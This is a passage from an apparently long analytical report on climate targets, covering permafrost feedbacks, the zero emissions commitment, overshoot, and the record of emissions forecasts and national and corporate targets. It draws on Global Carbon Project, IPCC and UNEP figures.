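Permafrost matters much more for claims about 2100. In the SSP1-2.6 runs, thaw and fire emit about 280 GtCO2e in the second half of the century, or between 5 and 6 a year. Human emissions are supposed to be near zero by then, so people would have to offset most of this with removals to keep it from adding to warming. The Global Carbon Project estimates that new and regrown forests now remove about 1.9 GtCO2 a year, about half of what permanent deforestation emits. Newer methods, such as machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, remove less in a year than fossil fuels emit in 30 minutes.

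The study's method of converting methane inflates these second-half figures. But Schädel and colleagues expect thawed soil to keep emitting after 2100, so a target met in 2100 may no longer be met in 2150.

### The zero emissions commitment

After carbon dioxide emissions stop, the ocean keeps absorbing carbon dioxide, which lowers its concentration in the air and cools the planet. The ocean also takes up less and less heat as its deep water warms, which lets the surface warm further. In most models these two effects roughly cancel for several decades, so temperature stays near its level at net zero. This is the main reason to expect net zero to halt warming.

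The cancellation is approximate. Lamboll and colleagues use a commitment of 0 ± 0.19 °C, and the IPCC's likely range is ± 0.3 °C. In the budget formula, 0.19 °C corresponds to about 420 GtCO2, more than three times the 1.5 °C budget.

Warming after net zero raises the peak temperature and shrinks the carbon budget, but cooling after net zero may come too late to lower the peak, in which case it adds nothing to the budget. When Lamboll and colleagues counted only the half of the range in which temperature rises after net zero, the 1.5 °C budget fell by 123 GtCO2, or 39%, and the 2 °C budget by 155 GtCO2, or 13%. If emissions decline in a straight line, losing 155 GtCO2 brings the net-zero date forward by about seven years, nearly as much as abrupt thaw and fire do.

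They treat this as an upper bound for two reasons. If emissions decline gradually, part of the commitment takes effect before net zero, when it can still lower the peak. And in most scenarios that reach net zero, emissions then go below zero, which offsets some of any further warming.

Reducing uncertainty about the zero emissions commitment would matter most for carbon budgets that give a high chance of meeting the temperature target. If the commitment were known to be exactly zero, the budget for a 50% chance of staying below 2 °C would barely change, but it would rise by 57 GtCO2 for a 66% chance and by 172 GtCO2 for a 90% chance.

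Permafrost raises the zero emissions commitment because thawed soil keeps decaying after human emissions stop. Only two of the 18 models in the main comparison of this commitment included permafrost carbon. Andrew MacDougall, who led that comparison, estimated in 2021 that permafrost would add about 0.06 °C (range 0.02 to 0.14 °C) in the 50 years after emissions stop, following total emissions of 1,000 PgC. That is well within the existing uncertainty, and he concluded that the commitment was still close to zero over a few decades, though the feedback would matter more over centuries.

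### Overshoot and the carbon that does not come back

Warming can no longer realistically be kept below 1.5 °C throughout, so plans that still aim for 1.5 °C allow an overshoot. JPI Climate's *10 Years after the Paris Agreement* (2026) puts the lowest peak in current scenarios at about 1.7 °C, at 50% probability. Carbon Brief reports a UN Environment Programme figure of 1.7 to 1.8 °C in the middle of the century. In both cases, returning to 1.5 °C by 2100 depends on removing carbon dioxide after the peak.

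By the budget formula, returning from 1.7 or 1.8 °C to 1.5 °C would take net removals of roughly 440 to 670 GtCO2 if a tonne removed cooled the planet as much as a tonne emitted warmed it. Over 50 years, that is 9 to 13 GtCO2 a year on top of the removals needed to balance remaining emissions. Further cuts in methane emissions would reduce the amount, because methane leaves the air within decades.

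Forster and colleagues consider the assumption of symmetry likely to hold for small overshoots, but some model studies found that it holds less well for large ones. Permafrost is one reason. When the climate cools, the ground can refreeze and protect the carbon still in it, but this does not recover carbon already in the air. Plants can return some of that carbon to the soil, but only slowly. Northern permafrost soils took more than 10,000 years to accumulate roughly 1,500 PgC, an average of at most 0.15 PgC a year.

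If warming exceeded 1.5 °C by 0.3 °C for long enough to release the full 63 PgC per degree estimated with OSCAR, the overshoot would add 19 PgC, or about 70 GtCO2. At their historical average rate of uptake, the soils would take at least 125 years to reabsorb that carbon. A short overshoot would release less, because thawed soil takes decades to decay. Where ice-rich ground has collapsed into a lake or slumped down a hillside, cooling does not rebuild the ice or the original surface, so the ground can keep emitting.

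The budget for a given final temperature therefore depends on the path to it, which the simple formula ignores. Thomas Gasser and colleagues examined this in *Nature Geoscience* in 2018, using an earlier version of OSCAR that included only gradual thaw. The table shows how much permafrost reduced the budget for a long-term limit of 2 °C.

| Path | Median reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Warming stays below 2 °C, and large removals prove feasible | 8% | 1–25% |
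| Warming stays below 2 °C, without large removals | 13% | 2–34% |
| Warming passes 2 °C by 0.5 °C, then returns | 16% | 3–44% |
| Warming passes 2 °C by 1 °C, then returns | 25% | 5–63% |

The ranges overlap heavily, so the size of each reduction is uncertain. The finding that the reduction grows with overshoot is better supported, because more warming thaws more ground and the released carbon does not return to it. Applied to the current budget of 1,050 GtCO2, the median reductions are about 85 GtCO2 for the first path and 260 GtCO2 for the last. A world that passed 2 °C by a full degree would therefore have to remove roughly 180 GtCO2 more to return to the limit, which is about four years of today's emissions. Abrupt thaw and fire would add to that.

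## The record of emissions forecasts and dated targets

Whether emissions fall by a promised date depends more on economies and governments than on the climate, and forecasters have a separate record on it. Their forecasts are usually close one year ahead, but over decades they have made large errors in both directions. Countries and companies have a mixed record of meeting their own target dates.

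### One year ahead

Every November the Global Carbon Project forecasts that year's fossil carbon dioxide emissions. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* describes separate estimates for China, the United States, the European Union, India and Japan, based mostly on monthly energy and production statistics. Estimates for other countries rely largely on expected economic growth and the trend in emissions per unit of economic output. Because the world has burned most of the year's fuel by November, the forecast is partly a measurement of emissions that have already occurred.

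The table compares ten of these forecasts with the growth that later data showed, in percent. The figures come from the project's annual publications.

| Year | Forecast | Stated range | Outcome | Outcome minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | −0.6 | −1.6 to +0.5 | +0.05 | +0.65 |
| 2016 | +0.2 | −1.0 to +1.8 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2017 | +2.0 | +0.8 to +3.0 | +1.6 | −0.4 |
| 2018 | +2.7 | +1.8 to +3.7 | +2.1 | −0.6 |
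| 2019 | +0.6 | −0.2 to +1.5 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| 2020 | −7 | No single range | −5.4 | +1.6 |
| 2021 | +4.9 | +4.1 to +5.7 | +5.1 | +0.2 |
| 2022 | +1.0 | +0.1 to +1.9 | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| 2023 | +1.1 | 0.0 to +2.1 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| 2024 | +0.8 | −0.3 to +1.9 | +1.1 | +0.3 |

In all nine years for which the project stated a range, the outcome fell inside it. The project usually reports uncertainties as one standard deviation, which should cover about 68% of outcomes. If these ranges follow that convention, the chance of all nine outcomes falling inside them was only 3%, so the ranges are probably wider than they need to be. The average error in those nine years was 0.35 percentage points, which is small compared with the 5% rebound in 2021 but nearly half the average annual growth of 0.8% over the past decade.

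Emissions came in above the forecast five times and below it five times. Earth System Science Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2015* (2015) wrongly forecast a decline because the team had misjudged China. It expected Chinese emissions to fall by 3.9%, but they fell by 0.7%, according to the project's own scorecard in Energi og Klima's *Projecting emissions one year ahead*. The next four forecasts were all too high. For example, the Global Carbon Project's *Global Carbon Budget 2018* (2018) forecast growth of 2.7% for that year, and the next edition, Openclimatedata's *Global Carbon Budget 2019* (2019), gave a figure of 2.1%. In 2020 the project took the median of four studies of the pandemic, which estimated falls of 6, 7, 7 and 13%. All four overestimated the drop.

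The forecast for 2026 is a 0.4% fall in emissions, to 38.2 GtCO2, with a range from −1.5% to +0.6%. Carbon Brief attributes the fall largely to a 1.9% drop in oil emissions after the Iran conflict closed the Strait of Hormuz. Coal emissions are still rising slightly. In two of the ten years in the table, 2015 and 2020, emissions exceeded the forecast by more than 0.4 percentage points. If that record is a guide, there is about a one in five chance that emissions will grow again in 2026.

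No long-range scenario included this conflict or the pandemic. Modellers don't try to date such events, because a shock matters over decades only if it changes what people build afterwards. Emissions fell 5.4% in 2020 but rebounded in 2021 to within 1% of their 2019 level. In the Global Carbon Project's release, Glen Peters of the Norwegian climate research centre CICERO makes the same point about 2026, that a one-year drop marks a peak only if structural change causes it.

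### Did emissions fall?

Revisions to past emissions estimates can make it hard to compare one year with the next. The 2025 edition of the carbon budget put that year's fossil emissions at 38.1 GtCO2. The 2026 edition raised the figure to 38.4, according to Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026). Its forecast for 2026 is 38.2, which is a fall from the revised 2025 figure but a rise from the original one. The revision is about twice as large as the forecast fall, so the change is visible only when both figures come from the same edition.

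The answer also depends on whether the total includes land-use emissions. Fossil emissions are likely to fall in 2026, but rising land-use emissions are taking the total to a record 43.3 GtCO2, up from 42.8.

UNEP, which counts all greenhouse gases, could not say whether emissions rose or fell in 2025. According to Carbon Brief, it estimated 58.4 GtCO2e, about 0.16 less than in 2024. Fossil carbon dioxide, nitrous oxide and fluorinated gases all increased, while land-use emissions, the least certain part of the total, fell by about 0.5 GtCO2e, partly because there were fewer wildfires. A year earlier, UNEP had put 2024 emissions at 57.7 GtCO2e, as IISD's *New NDCs narrow emissions gap but gap remains large* reports. The new figures imply about 58.5 for that year, a revision five times the size of the estimated decline in 2025.

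The stated uncertainty of ±5.5 GtCO2e exaggerates the uncertainty in trends, because many of the errors are the same every year and cancel out when one year is subtracted from another. A sustained fall of 2 or 3% a year would soon be clear, but a plateau could take years to tell apart from slow growth.

The gap between national inventories and the main scientific estimate is larger still, at 10.6 GtCO2e for 2023. Most of it arises because the two treat managed forests differently. According to Forster and colleagues, land was a sink of 3.8 GtCO2 a year in the inventories over the past decade, but a source of about 5 GtCO2 a year in the scientific estimate. The other 1.6 GtCO2e comes from the inventories' lower figures for energy, industry, farming and waste. Better local data may explain part of that difference, but atmospheric measurements generally indicate that countries report too little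 methane.

The inventory gap is larger than some of the emissions gaps that governments are trying to close. UNEP estimates that if countries fully delivered their current pledges, emissions in 2035 would be 6 GtCO2e above a path that stays below 2 °C. Whether the world has met a target can therefore depend on the accounting system, and countries judge their own targets by their inventories.

### Decades ahead

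Long-range scenarios usually build on the Kaya identity, which splits emissions into four factors:

emissions = population × GDP per person × energy per unit of GDP × CO2 per unit of energy

For small changes, the growth rates of the four factors add up to the growth rate of emissions, and small errors in those rates compound over time. If fossil emissions grew by 0.8% a year from the 2026 level, they would reach about 46 GtCO2 a year in 2050; if they shrank by 0.4% a year, they would fall to about 35. A one-year forecast could barely distinguish these paths, but by 2050 they differ by 11 GtCO2 a year.

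The IPCC's 1992 scenarios and those in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES) of 2000 assumed no new climate policy. Emissions accelerated soon after the SRES appeared. The Global Carbon Project's *Key Targets 2025* (2025) puts average growth in fossil emissions during the 2000s at about 3% a year, driven by China. Hardly anyone had expected the surge. In 2007 Michael Raupach and colleagues reported that emissions had grown faster since 2000 than in the most fossil-intensive SRES scenario. Martin Manning and colleagues replied in 2010 that emissions were still within the range of the full set. Both were right, because Raupach's group compared growth rates and Manning's compared levels.

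Growth then slowed to 0.8% a year, and the error changed direction. Matthew Burgess and colleagues found in 2020 that the IPCC's baseline scenarios had projected too much growth in emissions per person since 2005, largely because the economy had grown more slowly than assumed. In 2021, Jiesper Pedersen and colleagues compared four scenario families with emissions since 1990 and found that the medium scenarios in each had matched emissions well. This was partly because a decade of fast growth and a decade of slow growth averaged out, much as errors cancelled in some early temperature projections.

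The IPCC's 2013 report used the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), four scenarios named after their approximate radiative forcing in 2100. The table gives each scenario's fossil carbon dioxide emissions for 2025, interpolated between its values for 2020 and 2030. Actual emissions were 38.4 GtCO2.

| Scenario | Emissions in 2025 (GtCO2) | Compared with actual emissions |
|---|---|---|
| RCP2.6 | 30 | About a fifth too low |
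| RCP4.5 | 38 | About equal |
| RCP6.0 | 35 | About a tenth too low |
| RCP8.5 | 47 | About a fifth too high |

RCP6.0 has lower emissions than RCP4.5 at this stage because the numbers in their names refer only to the end of the century. A close match in 2025 therefore doesn't mean the world will follow RCP4.5 to 2100. The scenarios also have no assigned probabilities, so the spread from 30 to 47 isn't a forecast interval, and an outcome inside it isn't evidence about coverage.

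The result for RCP2.6 matters most for climate targets because it is the path most likely to stay below 2 °C. Fifteen years after modellers designed it, fossil emissions were more than a quarter above that path.

### The dispute over RCP8.5

In the RCP8.5 scenario, fossil emissions rise to about 105 GtCO2 a year by 2100. Keywan Riahi's team presented the scenario as a high-end path without climate policy. Many later studies and news reports treated it as "business as usual", the future to expect if governments did nothing more.

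Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that it was misleading to label the RCP8.5 emissions scenario "business as usual". The scenario requires coal use to increase roughly fivefold by the end of the century, but coal use has grown slowly since the early 2010s, while solar and wind power have become cheap. They wanted researchers to present RCP8.5 as an unlikely worst case and give more space to the paths implied by current policies.

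Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the scenario in the same year. They calculated that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of those in RCP8.5, and argued that it remained the best match up to the middle of the century. Hausfather and Peters replied that the agreement depended on estimates of land-use emissions, which are much higher than RCP8.5 assumes and made up for lower fossil emissions. This offset can't continue if fossil emissions stay flat, because those in RCP8.5 rise by more than 2 GtCO2 every three years.

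A second defence of RCP8.5 is that carbon feedbacks could produce its climate with lower human emissions. As a rough check, if fossil emissions stayed at today's level until 2100, their total would be more than 3,000 GtCO2 below RCP8.5. In the OSCAR simulations with weak emissions cuts, permafrost thaw and fire add 624 GtCO2e by 2100, about a fifth of that difference. Permafrost could make a middling emissions path noticeably warmer, but not as warm as RCP8.5.

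RCP8.5 is now most useful as a stress test. Its large forcing makes the response of ice sheets or soils easier to distinguish from natural variability, and a study can report what happens at each level of warming regardless of when that warming would occur. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the scenarios for the next generation of climate models, judged emissions that high no longer plausible, citing cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent trends.

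The dispute affects how to read research on feedbacks. Many permafrost and wetland studies give their largest estimates, such as the 80 PgC from abrupt thaw by 2300, for very high emissions. Those estimates can be sound as projections even if the emissions path they assume is a poor forecast.

### Solar power and ranges built from past errors

Forecasters have made some of their largest errors about solar power. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016. Greenpeace, which wanted faster growth, had projected 921 gigawatts by 2030, and capacity reached about 1,400 gigawatts by the end of 2023.

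The IEA says in its defence that its main scenario assumed existing policies and was never a forecast. This describes the method fairly, and new subsidies in Germany, China and elsewhere explain part of the error. But the IEA made similar underestimates in edition after edition, as growing production kept lowering the price of solar panels. It repeatedly assumed costs that were too high, so its projections would have been wrong even if policies had not changed.

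Solar power grew far faster than expected, but emissions still rose. According to the Global Carbon Project, solar, wind and electric vehicles now offset only about two thirds of the emissions that growing energy demand would otherwise cause. Peters said in CICERO (2024) that global fossil emissions had "been going to peak every year for the last 10 years". According to CICERO (2025), they had risen 10% since 2015, the year of the Paris Agreement. A good forecast of one factor in the Kaya identity therefore doesn't guarantee a good forecast of emissions.

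Lynn Kaack and colleagues tested a way to state such uncertainty in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (2017). They used past errors in the *Annual Energy Outlook*, the long-range projections that the US government's energy statisticians have published for decades. Some of those projections had missed by several hundred percent. For each quantity, such as coal production or the price of natural gas, they grouped the errors by how many years ahead the projection looked. They then fitted a normal distribution to each group and placed it around the newest projection, which gave a range that widened with time.

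Kaack and colleagues then scored the ranges on years they had not used to build them. A normal distribution based on past errors did comparatively well across many quantities. It outperformed the spread between the outlook's high and low scenarios, which readers would otherwise take as the uncertainty.

The one in five chance that emissions will rise in 2026 is a crude version of the same idea. The method works for 2026 because ten earlier forecasts can already be checked against actual emissions. There is little data for applying it to 2050, because few forecasts made 25 years ahead have reached their target year, and those that have cover overlapping years. A range built in 2000 from the errors of the 1990s would also have given little warning of China's boom.

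### Probability forecasts of emissions and warming

A few groups have assigned probabilities directly to future emissions. In 2003, Mort Webster and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) estimated that median warming by 2100 without climate policy would be 2.4 °C, with a one in forty chance of exceeding 4.9 °C. Six years later, Andrei Sokolov, Webster and colleagues repeated the exercise with a revised model and got a median of 5.1 °C. The group's central estimate was now an outcome it had earlier considered very unlikely, even though the world had barely changed in the meantime.

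Much of the difference arose because the team had reassessed how past volcanic eruptions masked warming and had adopted a new method for projecting economic growth that eliminated many low-emission futures. Global emissions have since grown much more slowly than in the 2000s. Both MIT estimates assumed no climate policy, so actual outcomes cannot strictly disprove either one, but the increase between them shows how much a stated range can depend on one model's structure.

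In *Less than 2 °C warming by 2100 unlikely* (2017), Adrian Raftery and colleagues forecast warming from past trends, without assumptions about future policy. They fitted a statistical model to each country's record since 1960 of population, GDP per person and carbon dioxide emitted per unit of GDP. They ran the model forward many times, with random variations like those of the past, and converted the emissions into warming. The median for 2100 was 3.2 °C, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 4.9 °C. The chance of staying below 2 °C was 5%, and the chance of staying below 1.5 °C was 1%. Past climate policies enter the model only through their effect on the trends.

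Peiran Liu and Raftery updated the work in 2021 with data up to 2015. The median fell to 2.8 °C and the range narrowed to 2.1–3.9 °C. They also estimated each large emitter's chance of meeting its Paris Agreement pledge, which was 2% for the United States and 16% for China. If every country met its pledge and kept cutting at the same pace after 2030, the chance of staying below 2 °C would rise from 5% to 26%. In 2025, Raftery's group lowered the median to about 2.4 °C and raised the chance of staying below 2 °C to 17%. Carbon intensity had fallen faster than before, but economic growth had offset the gain.

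These forecasts have held up reasonably well so far. The latest median is inside the 2017 range, and the low odds for the United States look justified now that it has left the Paris Agreement. But the median has fallen by 0.8 °C in eight years through two downward revisions, and a well-calibrated forecaster should be about as likely to revise upwards as downwards. Two revisions are too few to show a bias, and part of the change comes from new climate estimates, but the direction suggests that the 2017 model gave too little weight to a break with past trends.

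UNEP's projections have fallen too, though less steadily. When countries adopted the Paris Agreement, expected warming was 3 to 3.5 °C, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. UNEP's projection under current policies fell from 3.1 °C in 2024 to 2.8 °C in 2025 and stayed there in 2026. PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1 °C of the drop to changes in method.

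Projected warming if countries fully deliver their pledges fell from 2.6–2.8 °C in 2024 to 2.3–2.5 °C in 2025. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that it then rose to 2.6 °C. In his summary of the findings, the climate scientist Joeri Rogelj, a contributor to UNEP's assessment, attributes the rise mainly to policy reversals in the United States (Rogelj 2026). One election therefore worsened the outlook by about as much as all the previous year's new pledges had improved it.

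### Targets that have come due

The best-known dated path comes from the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 °C. In scenarios with little or no overshoot, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reached net zero around 2050. That finding did much to popularize the phrase "net zero by 2050". Emissions in 2010 were roughly 39 GtCO2, so the 2030 level would be about 21 or 22. Emissions in 2026 are 43.3 GtCO2, about 10% above the 2010 level. Reaching the 2030 level would mean halving them in four years, a fall of about 16% a year, whereas the pandemic cut fossil emissions by 5.4% in a single year.

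The path has failed as a plan, but the IPCC's climate science has not failed, because the IPCC had described a condition for meeting the limit. UNEP declared in September 2026 that the strictest paths from the time of the Paris Agreement were no longer feasible, according to Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares*.

National targets have a better record, at least in formal compliance. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries agreed to emissions limits for 2008–2012. Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that all 36 countries that took full part had complied, though nine emitted more than their limit and had to buy credits. As a group, the 36 emitted about 2.4 GtCO2e a year less than the protocol allowed. Most of that gap came from the collapse of industry in the former Soviet bloc, which happened after the 1990 base year but before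 the treaty. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada withdrew. Global fossil emissions rose by nearly half between 1990 and 2010.

The voluntary targets for 2020 had more varied results:

- The European Union promised a 20% cut from 1990. It had achieved about 24% by 2019, before the pandemic.
- The United States promised a cut of about 17% from 2005. It had managed about 13% by 2019, and the pandemic took it to about 21% in 2020.
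- Canada promised the same 17% and reached about 9%, even with the pandemic.
- South Korea promised emissions 30% below their expected level, but in 2016 it replaced the goal with one for 2030.

A simple count of targets met and missed would include the American target among those met, although the country was well short of it until the Covid-19 pandemic closed offices and airports. Such a count would also favor countries with modest targets. Rogelj notes that many countries on course to meet their current pledges had set them well above the emissions expected from existing trends.

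Xiaoyan Jiang and colleagues (2025) followed 1,041 firms with emissions targets that ended in 2020. Of these, 633 (61%) reported success, 88 (9%) missed their target, and 320 (31%) stopped mentioning it. The success rate was 88% among firms that disclosed a result, or 61% if the 320 undisclosed results count as misses. The true rate is probably in between, because some of those firms may have merged or changed how they report.

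The researchers found press coverage of only three of the 88 missed targets, and no significant reaction from investors or from the agencies that rate environmental performance. Announcing a target, by contrast, had improved firms' media coverage and ratings. If companies benefit from announcing targets and face no penalty for missing them, an announcement is weak evidence about their later emissions.

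None of these cases closely resembles a national net-zero target. Most past targets called for cuts of 5 to 20% over a decade or two, often from a favourable base year. Net zero requires a 100% cut, including in sectors such as steel, cement and farming, where emissions have hardly begun to fall. Confidence in a net-zero target should therefore be no higher than the success rate of these easier targets, and possibly much lower.

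### The pledges for 2030 and 2035

UNEP's emissions gap report of October 2026, *The point of return*, compares current pledges with two new paths that start from 2025. The first has the lowest achievable overshoot of 1.5 °C, with a 66% chance of limiting peak warming to 1.7–1.8 °C and about an even chance of returning to 1.5 °C by 2100. The second has a 66% chance of limiting peak warming to 1.9 °C. The table gives cuts in all greenhouse gases from 2025, with the ranges across scenarios in brackets. The figures come from UNEP's summary as reprinted on the blog Desdemona Despair (2026).

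| | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledges, fully delivered | 5–8% | 11–15% | – |
| Path below 2 °C | 11% (0–23) | 24% (9–51) | 37% (26–73) |
| Path with the lowest overshoot | 18% (15–36) | 45% (30–60) | 69% (60–76) |

Pledges would deliver between a quarter and a third of the cut needed by 2035 on the lowest-overshoot path, and about half or a little more of the cut needed on the 2 °C path. They would be within the 2 °C path's range but near its slow end, leaving steeper cuts for later. If fully delivered, the pledges would reduce emissions by 1.2 to 1.6% a year for ten years, compared with the 5.7% a year needed on the lowest-overshoot path. Emissions have grown by an average of 0.8% a year since 2016.

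That path also reaches net zero carbon dioxide in 2050 (2046 to 2058), the same date as in the IPCC's 2018 scenarios, but warming peaks 0.2 or 0.3 °C above their target. It needs about 320 GtCO2 of removals over the century to bring the temperature back down. The outcome is worse for the same date because emissions did not fall in the meantime. Every five years of emissions at the present rate adds about 200 GtCO2 and raises the peak by about 0.1 °C.

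Comparing successive UNEP reports can hide this. The 2035 gap between the pledges and the 1.5 °C path is now 16 GtCO2e, but it would be 25 GtCO2e if measured against the path in the 2025 report. Rogelj warns that the smaller gap is not a sign of progress, since UNEP had to adopt an easier benchmark after the earlier one became unreachable. This change of benchmark is a reason to score pledges against the path that applied when governments made them.

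In the most optimistic scenario in UNEP's October report, countries meet every pledge and net-zero target, and warming still reaches 2.1 °C. A UNEP study a month earlier had put peak warming at 1.8 °C, also under optimistic assumptions. The two estimates differ by 0.3 °C and fall on opposite sides of the 2 °C limit.

### Commitments that change what they predict

Supporters of a net-zero law can reasonably object to scoring its target like a weather forecast, because governments adopt such laws to change what investors, utilities and carmakers do, while a forecast has no effect on the weather. A target can succeed by causing the cuts it names, and even a missed target may leave emissions lower than they would have been. On this view, a demanding target that governments half meet is worth more than an easy one that they meet in full.

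Some evidence supports the objection. UNEP finds that climate policies have measurable effects, and that fossil fuel use has grown more slowly than forecasters expected ten years ago. During 2015–2024, fossil emissions fell significantly in 35 countries whose economies grew, up from 18 in the previous decade. The 35 countries produce 27% of the world's fossil emissions.

Isolating the effect of the targets is much harder, because countries with ambitious targets often have slow-growing, service-based economies that would have emitted less anyway. Nada Maamoun estimated in 2019 that members of the Kyoto Protocol emitted about 7% less than they would have without it, while a 2017 study by Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler found little or no effect. Both studies compared members' emissions with an estimate of what they would have been without the protocol, which nobody can observe. Falling solar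 prices add to the difficulty, because policies in a few countries helped lower them and the lower prices then cut emissions in other countries too.

The objection is a good reason to set targets, but it doesn't make countries more likely to meet them. Anyone who uses "net zero by 2050" to argue that warming will stay below 2 °C is using the commitment as a forecast, which needs a probability. That probability should include the effect of targets on behaviour. The record already reflects this effect, because the Kyoto members, the countries with 2020 goals and the 1,041 companies had all made commitments.
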